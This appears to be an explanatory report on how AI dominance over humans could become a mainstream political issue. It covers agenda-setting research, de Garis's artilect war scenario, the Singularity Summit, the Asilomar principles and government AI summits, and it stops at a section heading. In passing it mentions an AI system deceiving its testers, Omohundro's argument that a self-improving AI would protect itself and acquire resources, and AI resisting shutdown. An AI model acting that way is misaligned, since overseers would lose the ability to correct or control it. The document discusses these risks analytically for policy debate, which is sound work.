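# Strategies for Making AI Dominance over Humans a Mainstream Political Issue

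## What would it mean for AI dominance to become a political issue?

AI dominance is a state in which AI systems, not humans, hold decisive power over the future. This includes human extinction, but also a world in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer overrule AI systems. For decades, mainly technologists and futurists discussed the idea. A few expected it to become a political issue eventually, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who forecast a political split over whether to build such systems at all.

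People often use "superintelligence", "singularity" and "existential risk" as if they meant the same thing. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Such AI would not necessarily be in charge. If it reliably obeyed a government, it would give that government enormous power without producing AI dominance. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth escapes human control or prediction, usually because AI has begun to improve itself. The term is now used more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the change as one long exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It need not involve AI; an engineered pandemic could be one. People who agree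 on every technical point can still disagree about whether a comfortable but powerless humanity has lost its prospects, because that is a question of values.

The argument that people could lose control of AI goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid humans at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what is known as an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Researchers who fear AI dominance think nobody yet knows how to guarantee that condition, and that people would struggle to correct a system that plans better than they do and pursues aims they never intended. Sceptics mostly question whether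 machines could keep improving themselves this way, since each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observed that progress in a given technology tends to follow an S-curve, fast at first and then flat. The inventor Jeff Hawkins argued that a self-improving system would hit limits on computing power and end up in the same place a little sooner. In a 2017 email survey of machine-learning researchers, 29% rated the intelligence-explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct and 50% rated it unlikely or quite unlikely, though they answered years before the systems now in use. People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion, by gradually handing over decisions to systems they no longer understand.

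### Five stages

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, take three conditions for a politicised issue from earlier research: people hold opposing positions on it, the media cover it heavily, and the public finds it relevant. That describes an issue that has already arrived. Judging a strategy takes finer steps, because most strategies try to move people only part of the way:

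1. Awareness: people have heard of the issue.
2. Agreement: they think it is serious.
3. Salience: they give it weight against other issues.
4. Action: they vote, donate, call a legislator or march because of it.
5. Response: institutions do something, such as passing a law or setting up an agency.

Each step can fail even when the one before it has succeeded. Someone who has heard of AI dominance may know it from a film and think of it only as entertainment. Someone can tell an interviewer that AI might get out of hand without giving the issue any money or time, or putting it ahead of another cause. Gupta (2015), in *Anthony Downs, “Up and Down with Ecology”*, separates belief from attention using the example of global warming, which a person can think harmful and still give little thought. Salience is relative, so an issue can gain believers and become less salient in the same year if concern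 about rents or a war grows faster. And a voter who does put AI first may find that the two candidates on the ballot have the same view of it, or no view at all.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research on this last gap, where issues reach a government's agenda but still fail to become policy. One model it describes separates an "agenda window", in which advocates turn a problem into a proposal, from a "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers determine what happens to the proposal. In a later, more pessimistic revision of that model, the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something, and the bargaining over what to do has yet to start.

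The stages are a way to measure progress, but an issue doesn't have to pass through all of them. Officials sometimes act on a danger that the public has never heard of. Still, a claim of success should specify which stage it concerns, and the wording of a survey question usually shows which stage it measures. "How worried are you about AI taking control?" measures agreement, because the interviewer has raised the subject and left out competing issues. An open question about what the government should concentrate on comes much closer to measuring salience.

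### How issues gain and lose attention

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues come to receive the attention of the media, the public or lawmakers. The best-known study of it is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked an open question about the voters' main concerns, regardless of what politicians were saying, and over the same weeks measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters covered each issue. The voters' priorities matched the media's almost perfectly, with a correlation of .967 for major news items.

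That number needs some care because the paper's tables name only five issues, and a high correlation is easier to get with so short a list. McCombs and Shaw wrote that correlations do not prove an effect. Editors might follow their readers, although these editors were unlikely to be following Chapel Hill voters, since five of the nine outlets were national and the other four came from elsewhere. Many researchers copied the design, and a decade later *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* called the accumulated evidence mixed, with the direction of cause still in dispute.

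*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises more recent Swedish work that followed opinion over time. Issues came to seem more important to the public when the traditional news covered them heavily, but there was no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. If that holds elsewhere, occasional articles about AI dominance may have no measurable effect, even if their number doubles.

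Coverage can also make people think about AI without determining what they think it is. Framing influences how they understand it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. In his polling example, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

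The same thing can happen with a single fact about AI, such as a system deceiving its testers. One campaigner can present this as a defective product made by a careless company, with liability as the remedy. Another can present it as a sign that people cannot control what they are building, with stopping as the remedy. Both might win votes for a bill, but only the second is about AI dominance. Entman adds that frames also work by omission. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war likely later, and anyone who proposed negotiation fell outside the respectable debate. A debate between light and strict rules for AI companies could likewise exclude the option of not building superintelligence.

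According to the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account, attention and a good frame are still not enough to produce a law. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people recognise, policies that specialists work out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens and the streams can join. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and resources in a cause, try to join them before the window closes.

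US energy policy fits this pattern fairly well. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted every recorded founding, closure and replacement of a federal body from 1933 to mid-1982. Of the energy events, 4% fell in the 1960s and 54% from 1970 on. They point to the energy crisis and to policy initiatives from the environmental movement. In Kingdon's terms, a problem arose when some people already had proposals. AI dominance may lack workable proposals, and a policy window does little good if nobody has one ready.

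Kingdon's scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a predictive theory. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis want to rescue it, but they concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics find its applications lacking in rigour and that scholars use its terms without agreeing on their definitions.

A window often opens after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem. The urban riots of 1965 to 1967 did this for racism and poverty in American cities. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of such events depends on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. An AI accident with a disputed cause and no visible victims would do poorly on clarity, even if specialists found it alarming.

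Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem remains unsolved. At first, only some experts or interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms everyone else, and people feel confident that a quick fix is possible. They later learn how much a fix would require, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. They grow discouraged or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Downs thought the problems most prone to this cycle hurt only a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting in themselves. AI dominance is an extreme case of the first condition, since nobody has yet suffered from it, and it meets the second because AI benefits its users and the companies that sell it. It is less clear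 whether it meets the third.

Downs also noticed that agencies and programmes set up during the alarm tend to survive it. He was working from impressions, but the count by Peters and Hogwood supports him on this point. Organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it, and in the five policy areas they could compare, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Some of that increase may reflect a growing federal government, and moving an agency between departments counts as activity even when policy stays the same. Still, it gives advocates a reason to build something permanent during a burst of attention, which will probably not last.

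### Insiders and the public

Advocates can try to bring all this about in two ways. An insider strategy means persuading experts, officials and company leaders directly, with little publicity. A public strategy means persuading or mobilising citizens so that politicians respond to them. A public strategy starts by raising awareness, while an insider strategy tries to change institutions directly and may leave public opinion unchanged. The two strategies therefore have to be judged by different evidence. A poll showing that few voters care about AI dominance does not count against an insider campaign, because it would not detect a private briefing that changed a minister's mind.

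In practice, appeals to insiders and appeals to the public overlap. Of 74 Swedish newspaper opinion articles about AI that Bruinsma and colleagues examined, academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians only 14. A professor writing in a national newspaper is an insider by position who addresses ministers and the public at once. Voters may also take their views from their party. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Swedish voters followed their party representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, and not the reverse. Where that happens, winning over the party can win over the public. This probably works less well in the United States, where party cohesion is weaker and some research finds that state legislators are very responsive to public opinion.

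### AI as an issue and AI dominance as an issue

Much of the politics of AI is about jobs, the electricity and water that data centres use, what chatbots say to children, and privacy, not machines taking power. News coverage gives a rough idea of the proportions. Allaham and colleagues found 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some harm or risk from AI. Societal risks, which include job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of them, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. The existential category covers extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests, so it is close to AI dominance but not identical to it.

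These numbers are rough. A language model did the sorting, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was only 0.60 across all categories when checked against a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had hoped to include, and the sample ends two years ago. But the gap is seven to one, so a fair amount of misclassification would not erase it. Bruinsma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Swedish articles, which from 2022 onwards put more emphasis on short-term risks, by which they mean concrete problems rather than hypothetical or existential ones.

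Support for AI regulation is not by itself evidence of concern about AI dominance. One voter may want a data centre kept out of the county because of her electricity bill, and another may want age limits on chatbots because he has a thirteen-year-old. Both will tell a pollster that they favour stricter rules on AI, though they may think the idea of machines ruling people is silly. A person can also fear AI dominance but oppose a particular law because they believe it would only hand the lead to a rival country. Even when a coalition passes a law that helps those who fear AI dominance, such as a limit on data centres that slows the development of superintelligence, this would not show that the public shares their fear, since the law's supporters may all have had other reasons.

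Lawmakers make similar distinctions. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced how much attention the US Congress paid to AI in general and to its economic side. It had no such influence on attention to the ethical side, although policymakers' own interest in ethics was growing. Schiff's categories do not isolate AI dominance, so we can only guess where it would fall. But the findings suggest that a surge of public interest in "AI" could move Congress on jobs without drawing more of its attention to the question of control.

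## What did conferences such as the Singularity Summit achieve?

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1989) called for a world conference on AI dominance, or what he called the "artilect debate". "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his word for a superintelligent machine. He expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one human generation, and researchers to know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He thought the main question in world politics would then probably be who or what should be the dominant species. His article appeared in AI Magazine, a magazine for his own profession. Two other articles in the same issue, *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), were about expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies were buying at the time. Nobody seems to have organised the conference.

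De Garis also expected people to start caring about the issue through owning robots, with surprisingly little work from campaigners. In *The Artilect War*, De Garis (2001) imagined that within about a decade millions of people would own robots for cleaning, teaching, babysitting and companionship. They would replace them every few years, as people did with personal computers, and each new model would talk better than the last. Eventually the more reflective owners would notice that the gap with human intelligence was closing and ask whether anyone should limit how intelligent the robots became. He thought the commercial and military momentum behind these machines was so strong that only a mass political movement could stop them.

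De Garis took the story further in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper with the same title as the book. In his scenario, the debate spreads from technologists to the general public as the products get smarter every year. Political parties form around three positions: Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. As the dispute grows more heated, people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. The Terrans fear that they will soon be too weak to win, so they seize power and start killing Cosmists. The Cosmists have been following the Terrans' arguments and have weapons ready, and billions of people die in the resulting war.

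The later steps are the weakest. De Garis reached his figure of "billions" of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He put the artilect's abilities at trillions of trillions of times the human level by comparing raw processing speeds, about 10^16 bit flips a second for a brain and 10^40 for a handheld device that stores one bit on each atom. Engineers were supposed to reach that density by about 2020, but no product comes near it. The early steps are more believable, because people do learn about a technology by using it, and someone who has watched three versions of a product improve can see the trend without an expert's help. But he was too optimistic about the timing here as well. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he thought species dominance should be a mainstream issue by 2014, because of a Hollywood film he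 was advising on and Steven Spielberg's planned *Robopocalypse*. Spielberg postponed his film indefinitely in 2013.

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe people out. The vote usually split about evenly, ranging from 60/40 in favor to 60/40 against. He concluded that this even split would make the conflict he predicted more bitter.

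The votes are poor evidence for that. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just heard de Garis argue that such machines were coming. He gave no dates, places or head counts for the votes. The question presupposed that artilects are possible, so someone who found the idea absurd had no sensible answer to give. De Garis also noticed that most people, like him, were highly ambivalent. Ambivalent people can split evenly in a vote even if none of them would join a party over the question, let alone fight a war.

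Other AI researchers mostly attacked the premise. Chris Malcolm (2000) called the idea that robots would take over silly, and collected arguments against it in *Why robots won't rule the world*. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously, and complained about how much publicity it had received in newspapers, popular science magazines, television and radio. So by 2000 a fair number of people had heard of AI dominance in some form.

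Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was on de Garis's side of this argument, and his similar predictions drew similar criticism. When the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas Lectures for children, the committee of Britain's oldest and largest AI society objected in Times Higher Education's *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*. The committee wrote that Warwick had often repeated the claim that today's children would be the slaves of robots by their fifties, and that the profession had been wrong to let such opinions go largely unchallenged.

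Blay Whitby's *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000) gave a more careful reply to both men. Whitby accepted that machines could in principle come to dominate people but denied that this was inevitable. Warwick treated intelligence as sufficient for power, yet the most intelligent people do not run human societies. Both writers also assumed that a machine able to dominate people would be motivated to do so, which may only be a projection of human motives.

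The point about power is weaker than it looks, because it compares people with one another, and the differences between them are tiny next to those de Garis had in mind. The point about motives did need an answer, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered one at the second Singularity Summit in 2007. He argued that a self-improving system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

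The dispute was bad for publicity, whoever was right. Because De Garis and Warwick had gone to the public before persuading their colleagues, a journalist who checked the story with an AI department would probably hear that it was nonsense.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had a better platform. *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their use would not be limited to large governments. Unlike de Garis, who predicted a war and went on building artificial brains, Joy wanted researchers to give up, or "relinquish", the most dangerous lines of work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked in reply whether anyone should tell cancer patients that society was cancelling their treatments because someone might misuse the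 technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that a ban on advanced AI would fail because governments could not verify it.

Joy's essay may have had a small influence on US law. A December 2003 statute on nanotechnology research required officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The essay had contributed to the debate about nanotechnology's dangers, but this doesn't show that the clause came from Joy. The clause also restricted nothing. Joy did not build an organisation around relinquishment, and in 2005 he joined a venture-capital firm. His famous essay had drawn attention to relinquishment, but people had no regular occasion to return to the idea.

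### The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Ray Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence founded the Summit. The institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity that worried about how to make advanced AI safe. The first Summit took place at Stanford University in 2006. It moved to San Francisco in 2007 and San Jose in 2008, then alternated between New York and San Francisco until 2012. Each year about 25 speakers appeared over two days, and MIRI put the usual attendance at over 800.

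Many of the speakers were eminent, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Some rejected the whole idea of a singularity. Pinker had said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and his 2012 talk on the historical decline of violence did not mention it. None of the speakers seems to have held elected office, unlike Bernie Sanders, who appeared with Steve Bannon at the Washington event in September 2026.

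In a press release for the 2009 Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) described a conference "devoted to the better understanding of increasing intelligence and accelerating change" and promised participants the chance to network with business leaders. The organisers did not present the Summit as a political project. The institute was more direct with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In a conversation whose notes GiveWell (2011) published, the institute listed "evangelism" among its activities, which meant getting more people interested in its work to prepare for a future team that would build "friendly AI", or AI that is good for people. Recruiting a few gifted mathematicians requires a different audience from persuading voters, so the Summit could have served its purpose without changing public opinion.

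The Summit's price suited the narrower purpose. A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009, Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence* for Forbes. Two years later, a reader of Less Wrong, a blog where many of the institute's supporters met, complained that he could not persuade his family to come even at $485, when a weekend pass to Comic-Con usually cost less than $100. The reply was that the Summit did not yet have much corporate sponsorship.

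If 800 people had all paid full price in 2009, tickets would have brought in about $400,000, but the true figure was presumably lower. The institute told GiveWell that the event was "(slightly) revenue-positive", which suggests that costs were nearly as high as income. *SIAI—An Examination*, a review of the institute's finances, found that the Summit was its only source of programme revenue and produced a surplus in 2010. So the Summit roughly paid for itself, which few publicity campaigns do, by selling tickets to people who were already interested in the subject and had several hundred dollars to spend on it.

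### Did the mixed programme dilute the warning?

MIRI's list of the seven programmes contains 148 talks, panels and introductions. Only six have titles that clearly refer to danger from AI or to making AI friendly, and Singularity Institute staff gave four of those. Counting every title that hints at the subject, such as one on whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom", brings the total to about 14, just under a tenth. Eight titles are about ageing, regeneration or immortality. Titles are an imperfect guide to content. In "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", for example, Omohundro described a danger that the title doesn't mention. But a visitor choosing what to attend would have seen roughly these proportions.

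The organisers advertised the event in the same way. In their 2009 press release, they promised experts on "forecasting, venture capital, emerging technologies, consciousness and life extension". They described eight speakers, on subjects from mind uploading to the mathematical essence of beauty, and did not mention a danger from AI in any of the descriptions.

Press reports followed the programme fairly closely. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, vividly described AI dominance when he said that people would be "as powerless as jellyfish" after the singularity, but Myers gave the prediction one sentence before moving on to the crowd's favourite talk, on self-driving cars. After that talk, an insurance agent asked what would happen to the collision insurance industry if nobody died in accidents any more. Myers also wrote about brain implants, anti-ageing research and two London hedge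 fund managers who had flown in because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments.

A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, found the first day of the same Summit mostly dry and technical. Many speakers seemed to him to have reused talks from elsewhere and added a few remarks about the singularity at the start and end. He did not mention any danger from AI in his summary of the day.

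Three years later, Mic's *Human Immortality* focused its headline and opening on living forever. Its reporter, Hamdan Azhar, described a man in his sixties who asked Kurzweil, his voice faltering, whether the two of them would make it. Kurzweil thought they had a very good chance. The article gave a short paragraph to the view of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, that advanced AI was unlikely to serve human goals by default.

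Two of these three reports dealt with danger from AI, but only briefly, and gave more space to medicine or longer life. One covered investment. Headlines elsewhere were more mixed, and the early ones kept closer to machines surpassing people. The Associated Press asked in 2007 what would happen "when machines outthink us", and a British technology site reported in 2008 that an Intel executive expected the machines to get us in the end. Then *Time* put the Singularity on its cover in February 2011 as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". This was probably the Summit's largest audience, and most people who saw the cover on a newsstand would have learned nothing about AI dominance. These few articles cannot establish a trend, but they give little support to the idea that journalists played down a warning that the organisers had made prominent.

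It is harder to say whether a conference devoted to danger would have done better. It might have attracted a fifth of the audience and no reporters. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist, but argues that the public needs "evocative stories" to approach a complex technical subject. On that view, the promise of immortality drew in people who would then hear about the danger, and some who came for Kurzweil did hear Bostrom or the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. But nobody seems to have counted how many left more worried than they arrived. Azhar met a crowd that was mostly white, male, technical and between 20 and 40, and was struck by their certainty that the future would be radically different and better. An audience that leaves in that mood is more aware of superintelligence but no closer to agreeing that the danger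 is serious.

The mixture also hurt the conferences' standing among scientists, which was a serious problem if the aim was to recruit mathematicians. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. A commenter on the New Atlantis blog compared the speakers to Christians waiting for the Rapture, and a supporter of the institute complained on Less Wrong that academics could not tell its research from Kurzweil's ventures.

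In December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit, together with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. It did not disclose the price. It planned a larger event based on its own courses, which ranged from energy to entrepreneurship and design. Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and computer scientists. The institute would take a new name to avoid confusion between the two organisations, and it put more of its effort into technical research.

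MIT Technology Review (2017) later reported that the buyer was selling a $14,000, week-long course in "exponential leadership", which once drew 90 executives from 26 countries. The institute had helped to create a market for talk about accelerating technology, and the customers wanted to know how to profit from it.

### How DeepMind's founders used the Summit

Awkwardly, one of the Summit's best-known consequences was that it helped DeepMind find an early investor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were starting the London company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most things that people can do. They needed an investor who would take that aim seriously. According to the reporter Cade Metz's 2021 book *Genius Makers*, Hassabis and Legg arranged to speak at the Summit so that they could get into a party at Thiel's house, where Yudkowsky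 introduced them to him. Hassabis has said that he talked to Thiel about chess instead of pitching the company right away. Thiel invited them back and later invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

The programme is consistent with this account. MIRI's list for 2010 includes Hassabis on neuroscience as a route to AGI and Legg on measuring intelligence. Thiel is not among that year's listed speakers, so the founders could not have relied on sharing a stage with him, and the private party makes sense as their target. The evidence for what happened at the party is the recollection of people who were there. Sam Altman supported part of the story in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had got many people interested in AGI. Altman is not a neutral witness, since he runs a company that builds AGI and was teasing a critic, but he had little reason to invent the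 claim.

People who publicise superintelligence have to tell their audience that it may be possible and would be enormously powerful. A listener who accepts both claims may be frightened, or may want to build it first. De Garis felt both reactions, and admitted that he wanted to make his artificial brains as smart as they could be. About half of his listeners voted to build artilects after he told them that artilects might exterminate humanity. The problem would be worse at a Summit full of engineers and investors, who could act on the desire to build superintelligence in ways that a random sample of voters could not. One determined founder may have more effect than several hundred worried attendees who go back to their jobs.

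Still, it would be unfair to blame the Summit for DeepMind's existence, because the founders had already decided to start the company and might have found money elsewhere, perhaps a year or two later. Legg took the danger of extinction seriously, and a lab run by people who had never heard of it could have been worse.

The same circles also drew in people who wanted to reduce the danger. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, told GiveWell (2011) that the Singularity Institute was the first group to alert him to the problem of friendly AI. He credited the institute with this, not the Summit in particular, but he also called the Summit valuable. He spoke at it in 2011 and 2012 and later became one of the main funders of AI safety work.

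GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) gives a similar impression. Several readers had asked for a view on donating to the institute. Although the post is named after the conference, its author knew about the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Vassar. Blogs may have persuaded as many future donors as the conference did, for much less money.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, another former Summit speaker, held a very different kind of conference. The Future of Life Institute, which they had founded with three others the year before, invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies to meet with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. It sold no tickets and admitted no journalists. Tegmark blamed the media for much of the hostility between AI researchers and people who worried about AI, since nearly every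 article came with a picture of an armed robot. Without reporters present, researchers could admit to concerns without ending up in the news.

In effect, the organisers were dealing with the problem that had defeated de Garis and Warwick. AI researchers needed to hear the argument, in a form they could respect, before journalists asked them whether the danger was real. The meeting therefore concentrated on research that people could start immediately, such as how to check that a system does what its designers intended, and treated superintelligence as one topic among several.

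The results of the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico are easier to trace than the Summit's. Participants helped produce an open letter and a list of research priorities. Elon Musk, who attended, gave $10 million for AI safety research within days, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects from roughly 300 applications. AI researchers could now win grants for safety work. Good timing may explain part of this, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, machine learning was improving fast, and Musk had already been warning about AI.

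Keeping reporters out gave the organisers only limited control over the coverage. The technology writer malachiorion (2015) complained in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* that the press was deliberately misinterpreting the letter's purpose and message.

The Puerto Rico conference was closed, but people who wanted to build AGI still took part. Hassabis attended, and in December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, partly because he did not trust Google and DeepMind to have AGI to themselves. Unlike in 2010, the conference also led to funding for safety research.

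The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. Participants voted on a set of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% supported. One called for strict safety measures on systems that improve themselves, and another for developing superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The high threshold shows real agreement, but it also excluded anything that more than a tenth of the participants opposed, and the participants included the heads of AI companies. None of the principles called for a halt to developing superintelligence.

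California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles in 2018. In the stages from awareness to response, this counts as a response by a public institution, though there is no sign that voters had asked for one. It was about as weak as a response can be, because it imposed no duty on anybody.

### Government summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023, 34 years after de Garis asked for a world conference, the British government held something similar, without his involvement. The AI Safety Summit brought ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park, and one of the first day's discussions was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration listed problems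 of control among the reasons.

Unlike Kurzweil's audiences, the participants included governments that could set up public agencies. The declaration was not binding, but the British government used the occasion to launch an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the participants backed an international scientific report on AI's dangers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Bletchley also showed that people concerned about AI in general could resent a summit about AI dominance. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other signatories complained in an open letter that a small, closed event dominated by technology companies was focusing on remote dangers while AI was already affecting people's jobs and rights. That criticism probably helped to shape later summits, although their hosts also had their own reasons to broaden the subject. India and France wanted investment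 and a share of the industry, and a summit about why AI might be too dangerous to build would do little to help them get either.

Safety was one of three official themes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with innovation and inclusivity. The meeting still produced the most specific promise of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. About a dozen companies had published such a policy by early 2025. But each company set its own threshold and decided whether it had crossed it, and a company that broke its word faced no penalty.

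The organisers of the Paris meeting in February 2025 dropped safety from its title and called it the AI Action Summit. They put safety under "trust", one of five themes, alongside the future of work and AI in the public interest. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain refused partly because the statement contained too little about national security, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. A few days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

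Seven working groups prepared for the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. One covered "safe and trusted AI", and the others covered subjects such as skills, science, economic development and wider access to computing power. Little more than two years earlier, safety had been in the title of the summit series, and AI systems had become much more capable since then.

This looks like a faster version of Downs's attention cycle, except that his theory is about the public, which had little to do with Bletchley. A few officials and a prime minister had put AI dominance on governments' agendas, and other officials could take it off without losing votes. Each conference's host controls the programme for a few days, and the next host may want something different.

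The bodies that governments set up around the Bletchley summit lasted better than its agenda. Bengio's group published its first full report just before the Paris summit and another just before the one in New Delhi. The British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities under its new name.

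## Should advocates persuade insiders first or go to the public?

Advocates can read the short life of Bletchley's agenda as evidence that a few well-placed people can move governments quickly, or as evidence that nothing those people achieve will last unless voters want it.

For a long time, most advocates concentrated on insiders. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many of them read, recalls in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023, the conventional wisdom among people who worried about AI was that a worldwide pause was unlikely. They prepared instead for a race between companies whose outcome would depend on whether the leaders took the danger seriously. That meant persuading a fairly small number of researchers and executives rather than millions of voters.

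### The case for insiders

Ministers cannot check for themselves whether a future AI system would resist a shutdown, so they ask experts. De Garis and Warwick had struggled to be taken seriously because experts thought the idea was silly, which suggests that advocates should persuade experts first. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, still made this argument in 2024, in a dissent that MIRI published alongside its decision to turn to the public. She wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected more from a consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

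A public argument also has to be short, which makes it hard to revise. One reader of MIRI's announcement worried that MIRI might lose its credibility if it told everyone that making AI safe is very hard and researchers then appeared to make progress. The reader thought this could happen even if the progress was fake, because most people could not tell the difference.

If one party adopts a cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) gives the example of a large group of Democrats in Congress who in April 2025 called on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to stop using AI, although they also wrote that they supported lawful uses of AI in government. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so advocates of an international ban need votes from both parties.

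Finally, publicity can speed up the AI race. A president who hears that superintelligence would bring decisive power may want it for his country. But private persuasion carries the same risk, as the origins of DeepMind and OpenAI suggest.

### The case for the public

Insiders often have money at stake. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that many people's views on AI safety are sincere. But he thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals are Chinese and release models that anyone can download, and strict rules could keep them out. The companies' warnings may still be true, but a minister who hears about the danger mainly from AI companies will probably hear about remedies that suit those companies.

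A politician who becomes convinced in private also has little to gain by acting. Companies may fund her opponents if she regulates them, and voters who have never thought about the issue won't reward her for it. Her successor can drop the policy without losing votes.

There is also a democratic argument for going to the public, which doesn't depend on whether publicity works. Experts may know better than other people how likely AI systems are to escape control, but whether to accept that risk for the sake of new medicines is a question of values, and everyone would live with the result. Anyone who makes this argument has to accept the public's answer, even if the public wants to build such systems.

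Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes people who see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" and think advocates would be unwise to involve it. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous. In her view, too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, because badly designed rules would often just slow AI development. That follows if the danger is as great as she believes, but someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would worry more about delays to new medicines.

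### MIRI turns to research, then to the public

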